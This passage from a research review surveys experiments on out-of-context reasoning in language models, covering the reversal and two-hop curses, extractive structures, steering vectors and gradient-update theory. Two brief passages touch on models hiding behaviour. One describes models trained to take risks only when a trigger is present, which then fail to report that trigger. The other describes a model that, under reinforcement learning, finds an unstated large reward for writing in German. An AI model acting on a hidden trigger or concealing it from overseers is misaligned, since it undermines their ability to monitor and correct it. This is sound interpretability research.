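*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, measuring how the amount of question-and-answer data that a transformer can learn grows with the transformer's size. The results support the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps, but only once if it can write them out. In a comment on the post by Balesni's team, a researcher from the EleutherAI project estimated that answering without written steps takes about twice as many parameters as learning the single facts.

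The same arithmetic makes the failure of Balesni and colleagues' models less surprising. Each demonstration trio supplies two single facts and one two-hop question. For each trio, a model would have to store either a second copy of one fact, to compose, or the answer itself, to memorise. Both options take the same amount of storage, so there is no pressure on gradient descent to favour composition. Like the facts that Wang and colleagues set apart, the second facts in the 243 test trios never served as a second hop in training. Training also lasted only one pass through the data, far too few for grokking.

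Balesni and colleagues list the low ratio among the limits of their experiment, and add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one. Their result therefore shows what happens under one training setup, and doesn't rule out that a transformer could learn to combine facts.

### How many examples it takes

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about invented people and measured how much training it needed to combine two, three and four facts. In their larger dataset, 500 people each belong to one of five levels, and 20 relations such as "instructor" link each person to people on the next level up. The 100 people at the bottom level are the starting points for 20² × 100 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions.

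After training on half of these, the model answered 99.9% of the test questions correctly. With the same number of training questions, it answered 2.5% of three-hop questions and 2.0% of four-hop questions correctly. The table gives the smallest number of training questions the team tried that took accuracy above 80%.

| Length of chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy |
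|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest tried) | 99.9% |
| Three facts | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| Four facts | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The steep rise comes from the number of possible combinations of relations. When the team allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-fact chain, 20,000 questions were enough again, although the model still had to link four facts. Training on shorter chains before longer ones also considerably reduced the number of extra questions needed, but did not eliminate the need for them.

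In the four-hop model, the bridge entities appeared in successively deeper layers, as they did in Wang and colleagues' model. Yao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the number of layers a model needs for this step-by-step lookup grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Depth and data therefore both limit reasoning without written steps, and chain of thought relaxes both limits.

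The high scores in the table are for new combinations of familiar facts. The two-hop questions have only 2,000 possible second facts, so each was the second hop in about ten training questions on average. Wang and colleagues' model also succeeded under this condition. They also set apart some facts that their model saw only on their own in training. This experiment had no such facts, so it leaves open whether the skill extends to them.

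### Practice with some people does not help with others

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested that using ordinary sentences. They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies, with 100,000 invented people, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two groups so that everyone's friend and enemy were in their own group. The pretraining data included everyone's biography, but only people in the first group, the exposed group, also appeared in extra text about two-hop facts.

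Some of that extra text named the bridge entity, as in "Russ's friend is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing", and some left it out, as in "Russ's friend was born in Showing". The team wrote both kinds as normal sentences and as bare triples of subject, relation and object. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested them on questions about the remaining quarter and the second group.

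These are the results for a small model with the Llama design, as percentages of exactly right answers:

| Extra text about the exposed group | Exposed: one fact | Exposed: two hops | Second group: one fact | Second group: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 97 | 2 | 92 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave it out | 95 | 69 | 91 | 2 |
| Triples that leave it out | 98 | 77 | 99 | 1 |
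| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 99 | 78 | 87 | 1 |

The last column shows the main result. In the fourth row, the model has learned 99% of the single facts about the second group but can combine almost none of them. It still answers 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people. GPT-2 models showed the same pattern. Increasing their size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference without the extra text.

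The 77% may overstate how well the model learned to combine facts. Text that leaves out the bridge entity states the two-hop fact directly, so if that text included the facts tested later, the model could answer correctly by recall alone. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. The three-hop results support this, since accuracy stayed at 1–2% even for the exposed group.

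The second row of the table shows that text with both facts side by side did not help these models, whereas Balesni and colleagues' models succeeded when both facts appeared in one document. The difference may be because Balesni's team used much larger, fully pretrained models, but neither study tested this.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people without writing out the steps only if those people appeared in two-hop contexts during pretraining, and argue that this would also be true of larger models. Their evidence supports the conclusion for small models, two relations and wholly invented people. The success with mixed facts shows that it can't hold in every case. Russ was new to the models and had never appeared in a two-hop example, yet they sometimes gave his famous spouse's birthplace correctly.

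The models may need practice using the second fact as a second hop. A famous person's birthplace has probably been a second hop many times in pretraining text, while Hay's never has. This explanation would reconcile the mixed result with both Wang's and Karmim's findings. It fits the EleutherAI study less well, because in that study's synthetic data the first fact also had to appear as a first hop in some other two-hop question.

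Famous people also appear in far more contexts than Hay does, and that alone may lead a model to form a more usable representation of them. In the discussion of their post, Balesni's team offer both possibilities and say they have no good explanation. A useful test would swap the two kinds of fact, so that a real first fact leads to a newly taught second one. If practice with the second fact is what counts, models should fail this test. The team did not try it, though one of them points to a similar experiment by the researcher Jiahai Feng.

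## When do models apply facts from training without a reminder?

A model is most likely to apply a new fact from training when the rest of the inference relies on what it learned in pretraining. Varied wording in the training text also helps in some experiments, and larger models tend to do better. Any common explanation of the two curses has to allow for these successes, though some of them constrain it less because they don't depend on the kind of stored fact that the curses involve.

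### A new fact as the second step

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) ran the swapped test, in which a real first fact leads to a newly taught second one. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an openly available model, on 20 sentences such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". They then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, which the model had to recognise as Tokyo. For comparison, they put the new fact first by teaching the model facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asking what language people speak in the city John Doe is from.

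The team ranked the right answer among 20 options by the probability the model gave it. A rank of 0 means the right answer had the highest probability, and random guessing gives an average rank of 9.5. After fine-tuning, the mean rank was 0.00 when the new fact came first and 1.80 when it came second.

The mayors are invented, so the model can't have practised using these facts as a second step during pretraining, which shows that practice with the particular fact isn't necessary. But the model was already very familiar with Tokyo. In the invented trios that Balesni and colleagues' models failed on, the bridge entity was as new as the facts about it. An unfamiliar bridge entity is therefore a more likely obstacle than an unpractised second fact.

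Ranking the correct answer highly among 20 options is easier than producing it exactly, and the result is sensitive to the learning rate. With a rate about three times higher, the model seemed to learn the facts just as well but was much worse at drawing inferences from them. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models of similar size could all use a new fact as the first step of an inference with at least one learning rate. They did worse when the new fact was the second step, although the correct answer's rank still improved.

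### What an extractive structure is

Feng and colleagues explain these successes by what they call extractive structures. An extractive structure is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together turn a stored fact into the answer to a different question. When the model uses "John Doe lives in Tokyo" to answer "Japanese", the parts have three roles:

- Informative components hold the new fact, as changes that fine-tuning made to their weights. They turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo".
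- Upstream components process the prompt so that the informative components receive "John Doe" in a form they respond to.
- Downstream components take "Tokyo" and produce "Japanese", using knowledge from pretraining.

To find out which component has which role, the team compared the model before and after fine-tuning. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model. The informative score of a component C is

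I = R[W → W′] − R,

where W → W′ means giving C its fine-tuned weights and leaving the rest of the model alone. If that one change makes the right answer more likely, C holds part of the fact. For the downstream score, C keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. In practice, the team estimated all three from gradients, because testing every component separately would take too long.

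When the new fact was the first step, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the person's name. When it was the second step, they were mostly MLPs in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. This matches the two-stage lookup in the small grokked models and predicts that a fact stored only in the early layers should work as a first step but not as a second, while a fact stored only in the late layers should do the opposite.

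The team tested this by freezing some of OLMo's 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table gives mean ranks, where lower is better.

| Frozen layers | New fact first: recall | New fact first: inference | New fact second: recall | New fact second: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

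The model recalled the facts perfectly whichever part of it was trained, but it could use them in only one of the two positions. Perfect recall is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason with a fact.

The result may also explain why one attempt to fix the two-hop curse failed. Balesni and colleagues trained their second facts into layers 12–24 of a 32-layer Llama model. Those layers may have been too early, since second facts confined to the first 24 layers of OLMo hardly worked. This is only a possibility, because the two models differ and the bridge entities in the failed attempt were also unfamiliar.

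### Why the order of training matters

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns an extractive structure in pretraining when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose the model has learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence about which language that person's neighbours speak. Gradient descent can lower the loss by memorising the new sentence or by strengthening a route from the stored fact to its consequence. The second requires the fact to be stored already, so it can't happen if the consequence comes first in training.

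To test this, the team invented a rule that no model could have learned already. They assigned an animal to each city and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on the "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences for 80 people, with all the facts first, all the consequences first, or the two mixed. They then trained it on only the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested it on the "wug" consequences.

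The model learned its training sentences in all three orders. As the hypothesis predicts, it was significantly worse at drawing the new inferences when the consequences had come first. But it did not fail completely, and in some settings the other models did about equally well with either order. The team concludes that an unknown mechanism also contributes.

In a second test, the team trained one copy of the model on the facts and then on their consequences, and recorded how the second stage changed the weights. They added that change to another copy that had learned different facts about the same people, for example that John Doe goes with Paris instead of Tokyo. This copy should still answer "tiger", the animal for Tokyo, if the change contained only memorised answers, but should give the animal for Paris if it contained a mapping from cities to animals.

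The model's answers mostly switched. The mean rank of the new right answers improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control that used the weight change from training on the consequences alone. The old answers also became more likely, with a mean rank of 3.30, so the model had memorised some consequences as well as learning the rule.

These results distinguish storing a fact from being able to use it. A model may store a new fact in the usual way but fail to apply it because earlier training never built the pathway needed to answer the question. That could explain many failures of out-of-context reasoning, including some two-hop failures. It explains the reversal curse less directly, because many facts appear in both directions in ordinary text, so a model should have the chance to learn a backward pathway.

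### Which known facts support new learning

Models can also use some facts from pretraining more than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested eleven models on 70 relations, such as the continent of a place. They gave each answer a random label, for example "crab" for Europe, and fine-tuned the models on the labels of some places without mentioning continents. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should give "crab" for Munich if it uses what it knows about continents.

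How well the models did this depended mainly on how simply they encoded the original fact. The team trained a linear classifier to read the continent from the hidden state at the place's name. Across relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with success on new places at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the team controlled for four other factors, including how well the model could recall the fact. Mehri and Schütze call facts "inert" when a model can recall them but can't build on them in a given task.

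This supports the idea that how a model stores a fact affects what it can do with it. But the experiment needed at least five subjects for each answer, so it excluded one-to-one facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay", which most reversal tests use. The evidence is also correlational, because the study didn't make a relation easier to read and then check whether the models generalised better.

### Acting on a description

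To imitate the fictional chatbots in *Taken out of context*, a model has to behave in a certain way instead of naming a person or place. Berglund and colleagues described seven chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives the calling code of a country, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. When they asked it to answer as a named chatbot, it did the right task at most 6% of the time. The model without this fine-tuning scored 2%, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the scoring.

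They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks did not make up for a lack of paraphrases. With both, larger models were more accurate.

Work by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests why wording matters. When each biography appeared in only one version, their models learned to predict over 99% of the facts in the training text, but answered almost no questions about people who were not included in the question practice. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) distinguishes learning that words appear together from learning the fact that links them. Models fine-tuned on the paper's "narrative" texts did badly at reasoning with the facts, while those fine-tuned on its "referencing" texts did reasonably well, including on two-hop questions.

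Models don't always need paraphrases to draw inferences from a fact. Feng and colleagues found such inferences after training on a single sentence per fact, although they tested for them by ranking 20 options, which can detect a weaker effect than the chatbot test. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao and colleagues found that training on questions and answers generalised much better than training on articles, but models still struggled to use the new facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

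With enough data, even the smallest models in the chatbot experiment could recall a chatbot's description in response to prompts they had not seen in training, but they were much worse at acting on it. As in OLMo, the models often failed to use a fact that they had stored in their weights and could retrieve when prompted.

The models did even worse on the harder version, which names only the chatbot's maker and so requires facts from two documents. The best model, a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, averaged 9%. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the test questions in German, as the task required, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two documents.

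A fact that rarely shows in a model's answers can still affect what the model learns next. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small LLaMA model, already trained on the chatbot descriptions, to write film reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model that had not been trained on the description of Pangolin never found the larger reward.

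### From behaviour back to a name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about the names and habits of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave each model a conversation containing replies in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

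After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and Axolotl, the next most frequent name, less than 1% of the time. Without any sample replies, it called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, so the German replies strengthened an existing tendency. The method failed for the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style than before. GPT-4o mini showed no ability to infer a chatbot's name from sample replies.

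In the Pangolin result, the model goes from a behaviour to a name. This is an exception to the reversal curse only if the training questions always went from the name to the behaviour. If some of them asked which chatbot answers in German, the model had already learned the link in the direction it needed, and only had to recognise German replies as an instance of "answers in German".

The descriptions also made later training faster. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. The model already trained on the Axolotl descriptions reached a share of about half after four stages, while one without that training took seven. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference.

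### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and places with codenames such as "City 50337". One of the codenames stood for Paris, but the training data never stated which city any codename stood for. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden places, and each hidden place had about 5,000 training examples. When asked what the codename stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

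In another task, Treutlein and colleagues gave simple functions, such as x + 14, random names and trained the models only on inputs and outputs. The models could often write the function's definition. They also learned the bias of a coin from examples that each showed one flip. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so remembering a single example could not have been enough. However, performance was unreliable, and the models struggled with more complex functions. When asked to compose two of the functions, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

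Models could also invert a hidden function, giving x for a known f(x), although x always came first in training. This is compatible with the reversal curse, because a model that has inferred that the function adds 14 can subtract 14 using arithmetic it learned in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues give much the same explanation. A model has no such rule for calculating the reverse of "Russ's spouse is Hay".

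They also tested whether a model could give a function's codename from its definition, which is a closer parallel to reversal. The models again had some success. If the question listed the candidate names, a model could have checked each one in the forward direction, as may have happened in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

### One added direction

A simpler explanation may account for much of this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B. They also trained the model to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, then asked it whether it was inclined to take risks. They fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

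They then examined what the additional weights contributed at each token. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, fine-tuning had learned to add one vector v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + v.

Researchers call v a steering vector. A steering vector trained directly, with no other change to the model, worked as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. For safe choices, several of the words closest to the vector that LoRA had learned were about caution or reduction. The proposed explanation is that the base model already represents ideas such as caution and uses them in many tasks, so fine-tuning only has to push the hidden state towards one of these ideas to bring in everything the model connects with it.

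This explanation fits the risk task well. The model becomes more cautious whatever the prompt, and it describes itself as cautious. It doesn't have to pick out one fact from many, as it does when asked who Hay's spouse is. A model could therefore pass this test and still show both curses.

The city and function tasks are closer to fact recall. In these tasks, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename, so that "City 50337" became a name for a city the model already knew. The model then needs no new reasoning to answer questions about the city's country or food, because it can answer them the same way it does for the real city. This stores the fact in only one direction, since a vector added when the model reads "City 50337" lets it get from the codename to Paris but not back.

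The experiments show that a vector is enough in Gemma, but they don't show that the same thing happened in GPT-3.5. LoRA on all layers, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, achieved almost nothing on the city and function tests. The team also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, but neither LoRA nor a vector led them to report the trigger. That task therefore can't show whether the explanation extends to conditional behaviour.

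Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, provide separate evidence of how much a model can learn through a vector for each name. They added new words to two models and trained only the input vectors of those words, using yes-or-no questions about whether one was equal to, smaller than or contained in another. When the training data included varied examples, Llama 3 8B could answer new questions about equality that depended on symmetry or on a chain of statements. When the data included only the minimum needed to deduce the answers, the results were inconclusive. Every question named both items, so the models never had to produce a missing name or find a bridge entity by themselves.

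Wang and colleagues didn't test stated facts such as Pangolin's habits or the mayor of Tokyo. A single vector added to every prompt could not give seven chatbots seven different behaviours, or match 20 cities with 20 mayors. A separate vector for each name could, but a theory of fact storage would still have to explain how the model looks up the right one. The mayor result is the hardest of these successes to reconcile with a shared cause, because the model stored a new fact about a particular city and then used it as the second step of an inference it had never seen.

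## Can one property of gradient updates produce both curses?

One property of gradient updates can produce both curses in very simple models. When such a model trains on "A is B", gradient descent strengthens the link from A to B, but it doesn't strengthen the link from B to A or link A to whatever B leads to. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) proves this for two small models. The proof is the most direct argument that the two curses share a cause. It is strong for reversal but weak for two-hop questions, because its model for those can't give different answers to "Who is Russ's spouse?" and "Where was Russ's spouse born?".

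### One training step

The simpler of the two models reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector of d numbers, its embedding, and training changes only a d × d matrix Θ. The model's score for token y after token x, known as the logit, is

l(y | x) = xᵀΘy

and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(l(y | x)) / Σᵥ exp(l(v | x)).

This model is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in x and, separately, in y. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a simplified one-layer transformer.

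Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x). One gradient step of size η on the pair x→y changes the matrix like this:

Θ ← Θ + η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ

Here ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, each weighted by the probability that the model currently gives that token after x.

The effect is easiest to see with one-hot embeddings, where each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The logit l(y | x) is the entry of Θ in row x and column y, and x(y − ȳ)ᵀ is zero outside row x. So a gradient step on A→B raises the entry for B in row A, lowers the other entries in row A, and leaves every other row unchanged.

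The reverse question depends on row B, which this step doesn't change. The two-hop question from A to C depends on row A, where only the entry for B rises. Zhu and colleagues use "asymmetry" for the failure to strengthen B→A and "intransitivity" for the failure to strengthen A→C.

As an illustration (the numbers are not from the paper), take a vocabulary of four tokens: A for Russ, B for Hay, C for Showing, and an unrelated word D. Every entry of Θ starts at 0, so every token has a probability of 0.25 after any other. One step of size 1 on A→B changes row A by

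(0, 1, 0, 0) − (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) = (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25),

and the probability of B after A becomes e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 0.48. A step on B→C does the same for C in row B. These are the rounded probabilities after both steps:

| Token in the prompt | A next | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Russ) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B (Hay) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
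| C (Showing) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D (unrelated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model has started to learn both facts, but the probability of Russ after Hay has fallen from 0.25 to 0.17, and so has the probability of Showing after Russ. The probability of the unrelated word has fallen by the same amount, so the right answers to the reverse and two-hop questions are no more likely than a wrong one. A second step on each fact raises the probability of the trained answer from 0.48 to about 0.65 and lowers that of each other word from 0.17 to about 0.12.

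### What the theorems prove about reversal

Zhu and colleagues' theorems about the bilinear model don't need one-hot embeddings. They assume random embeddings with so many dimensions that any two are almost at right angles. The training data consist of n pairs, such as authors and their books. The model sees all but one of the pairs in both orders and the remaining pair, x₁ and y₁, only as x₁→y₁. Let L be the training loss and L_rev = −log p(x₁ | y₁) the loss on the missing reverse question. Theorem 1 is that for any ε between 0 and 1, if d is large enough, then with high probability

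L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t during training. With ε = 0.01, for example, when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its own.

Theorem 2 restates this with thresholds. It covers any target for the training loss, however low, and any level below log(m/2) for the reverse loss, where m is the vocabulary size. If d is large enough, the reverse loss is still above that level when the training loss first reaches its target. At a loss of log(m/2), the right answer has a probability of 2/m, only twice what uniform guessing would give it.

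The other pairs appear in both orders, which is plenty of evidence that the relation can be reversed. This doesn't help, because training on those pairs mostly changes the links of other tokens. Training on reverse questions about other people likewise didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The theorems also apply to fine-tuning a pretrained model, provided that its initial predictions of the new facts are close to chance.

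For 10 pairs and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the formal version of Theorem 1 requires an embedding dimension d above 10¹⁸, while real models use a few thousand dimensions. This requirement seems to be a weakness of the proof, since the curse also appeared in the team's experiments with far smaller embeddings.

Theorem 3 extends the result to a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation and predicts a second entity. As training continues, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, but the probability of the reverse answer never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* derives a similar result for two-token sequences under gradient flow, which is gradient descent idealised to have infinitely small steps. The asymmetry therefore also arises outside the training procedure that Zhu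 and colleagues assumed.

### Why the two-hop theorem is weaker

For two-hop questions, Zhu and colleagues add a relation ⇝, meaning "leads indirectly to". The training data contain A→B, B→C and A⇝C for some trios, but only A→B and B→C for others. For the trios without a two-hop example, Theorem 4 gives

p(B | A →) → 1, p(C | B →) → 1, and p(C | A ⇝) ≤ 1/M.

They take this as an explanation of why chain of thought helps.

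But the model has a limitation that makes the failure inevitable. Its prediction depends on the two tokens in the prompt, x₁ and x₂, in this way:

p(x | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y_{x₁,x}) / Σ exp(Y_{x₁,x′})

The matrix Y corresponds to Θ. The relation x₂ doesn't appear on the right-hand side because this simplified transformer doesn't let the last token of a prompt attend to itself, which leaves only the entity. The model therefore gives exactly the same answer to "A →" and "A ⇝", so if it answers B to one with near certainty, it must also answer B to the other.

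The last part of Theorem 4 thus follows from the first part, whatever the model trains on. Even direct training on A⇝C wouldn't let the model answer both questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues contrast their study of how models learn with earlier work on what transformers can compute, but the two-hop failure in this model is a limit on what it can compute.

The same simplification does not weaken the reversal theorem. In the reversal data, each entity starts only one kind of sentence, so the entity alone determines the answer. The model can store A in row B, and it does so for pairs that appear in both orders. For the other pairs, row B stays empty only because nothing in training fills it.

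Even if a one-layer model could read the relation, it couldn't find Hay and then use Hay to find Showing, because it has no second lookup. It could answer the two-hop question only through a direct link from Russ to Showing. A deeper model doesn't need that link, because it can look up the bridge entity first, as Wang and colleagues' grokked model did. Intransitivity explains why direct links don't form by themselves, but it doesn't show that a model can't use the bridge entity.

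Extra layers help less with reversal. They allow more lookups, but a lookup that starts from Hay finds what followed Hay in the training text, and none of that text led back to Russ.

### Tests on deeper transformers

Zhu and colleagues' experiments on multi-layer models are an important check because depth matters so much for composition. They trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch with a vocabulary of 800 tokens. In the reversal experiment, the models were trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. After 3,000 passes through the data, they predicted the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 missing reverse sentences they did no better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The results are averages over ten runs.

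The failure persisted with 12 or 48 layers, vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, names two or three tokens long, other ways of encoding position, and trainable or frozen embeddings. But when the prompt contained the forward statement, similar models learned to complete the reverse statement, even for combinations of entities they had not seen in training.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the asymmetry inside the 24-layer model. They measured the "weight" from A to B as the logit of B when the prompt is A alone, and found it large in trained directions and close to zero in untrained ones. In the bilinear model with one-hot embeddings, that logit is an entry of the weight matrix. In a 24-layer transformer, it is the output of the whole network, so measuring it is much the same as asking the reverse question again without the relation. The result confirms that the model behaves asymmetrically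 but doesn't show where in the weights the asymmetry comes from.

The two-hop experiment used 140 trios whose two-hop answer appeared in training and 60 whose answer did not. The same kind of model learned all the single facts but again did no better than uniform guessing on the missing two-hop answers. The model had 24 layers, which is plenty for a second lookup, so this result is better evidence about composition than Theorem 4.

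The failure could also have a cause other than intransitivity. The training data contained 400 single facts and 140 two-hop examples, or 0.35 per fact, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. The second facts in the 60 test trios never served as a second hop in training, so Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the upper layers hold no copy of such facts, predicts the same failure. To separate the two explanations, Zhu and colleagues would have needed many more two-hop examples per fact, and test facts that had served as second hops in other training examples.

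### One defect or two?

In the simple models, each training example strengthens only the link it states. This one property of gradient updates produces both the asymmetry of the reversal curse and the intransitivity of the two-hop curse. But a change that removes the asymmetry doesn't necessarily remove the intransitivity.

In the four-token example, the model can reverse what it learns but still can't combine two facts if we force the two entries for each pair of tokens to stay equal, so that Θ_AB = Θ_BA. Each entry then receives both of the updates that the two would otherwise have received separately. After the same two training steps, the probability of Russ after Hay rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, but the probability of Showing after Russ still falls, to about 0.20.

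Zhu and colleagues consider such constraints impractical for real language models, because someone would have to write them in for every relation. A loss function that treated both directions alike would be too broad, since a model trained on "John is tall" might also learn "tall is John". Zhu and colleagues don't claim a complete theory of the two curses, and they list a unified account of these and similar reasoning failures as future work.

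*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) proposes another way to remove the asymmetry. It suggests that reversal fails because training on "A is B" updates only the tokens in the context, and B is not among them. An energy-based transformer takes the candidate answer as part of its input, so both A and B are present during the update. Nobody has tested whether this reduces the reversal curse. Even if it did, Zhu and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect two-hop questions to improve, because A and C still never appear together.

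The direction of learning may also matter in ways that the theory leaves out. In the bilinear model, B→A is as easy to learn as A→B when both are in the training data. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on mappings between random strings and found that they learned the inverse mappings less well. An inverse mapping can have several right answers, which makes some loss unavoidable, but a gap remained after subtracting that loss. In one setting the gap was 1.16 nats of cross-entropy, far larger than for an MLP trained on the same data. This suggests that causal transformers have some further difficulty with inverse mappings, even when training includes them.

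### When the tokens are related

The theorems also assume that the entities' vectors have almost nothing in common. Without that assumption, a step on x→y changes the logit of any token v after any token u by

Δl(v | u) = η (u · x)((y − ȳ) · v).

So what the model learns about x carries over to u to the extent that their vectors overlap. For the reverse question, x is A and u is B, so the change is close to zero if their vectors are at right angles. For the two-hop question, a step on B→C raises the logit of C after A if the vectors for A and B are similar.

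In Zhu and colleagues' multi-layer models, most of the learned embeddings were still almost at right angles to each other after training, so the assumption is reasonable for arbitrary names like Russ and Hay. The researchers also tested related names, such as A7, B7 and C7, in which one token was a letter for the entity's place in the chain and the other was a number shared by the whole trio. With these names, the models could answer unseen two-hop questions. They may have learned to copy the number and change the letter without using B7, so this isn't clear evidence of composition. The result does show that the failure depends on how the model represents the entities.

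Training can also create relations between representations that seem to help with reversal. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compared models that could reverse family relations with models that could not. It tested whether a bilinear function of the hidden states, fitted separately to each relation, could identify the right relative. In the models that could reverse, accuracy was high for every relation and peaked in the middle to late layers, while in the others it was close to zero. This structure can in principle work in both directions, because xᵀMy = yᵀMᵀx. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the reversal theorems describe models that haven't learned such a structure rather than a permanent limit of transformers.

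Attention multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. As a third simplification, Zhu and colleagues merge the two into one. The merger changes little for reversal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the matrices separate in a one-layer transformer and proved that training in only one direction still gives the right reverse answer exactly the same score as every other candidate name. They also proved that the same model can reverse if the training data include examples that map each entity to itself. The merger matters more for other kinds of inference. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that only the model with separate matrices could do the out-of-context reasoning they tested.

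### What the theory predicts for other out-of-context reasoning

Taken literally, the theory would rule out most out-of-context reasoning. If embeddings are fixed and unrelated, learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" can't change a model's answer to a question about the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Feng and colleagues found that it did change OLMo's answer, so the theory with fixed, unrelated embeddings can't describe pretrained models.

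The update rule is compatible with their result. In a deep network, the update to each weight matrix has the same form, with that layer's input in place of x. A new fact about Tokyo can therefore affect the answer to the temple question if the two prompts have produced similar hidden states by the layer where the fact is stored. This would also explain why the new fact worked well as a second step only when the late layers could store it, since the earlier layers can first determine that the temple is in Tokyo.

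With this change, the theory allows for successful OOCR, but it no longer predicts by itself which inferences will fail. That depends on which prompts lead to similar hidden states, and Zhu and colleagues' theorems don't cover how pretraining produces those similarities. The theory also explains little about tasks such as imitating Pangolin, where the model has to turn a description into behaviour.

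### Facts as arrows in a graph

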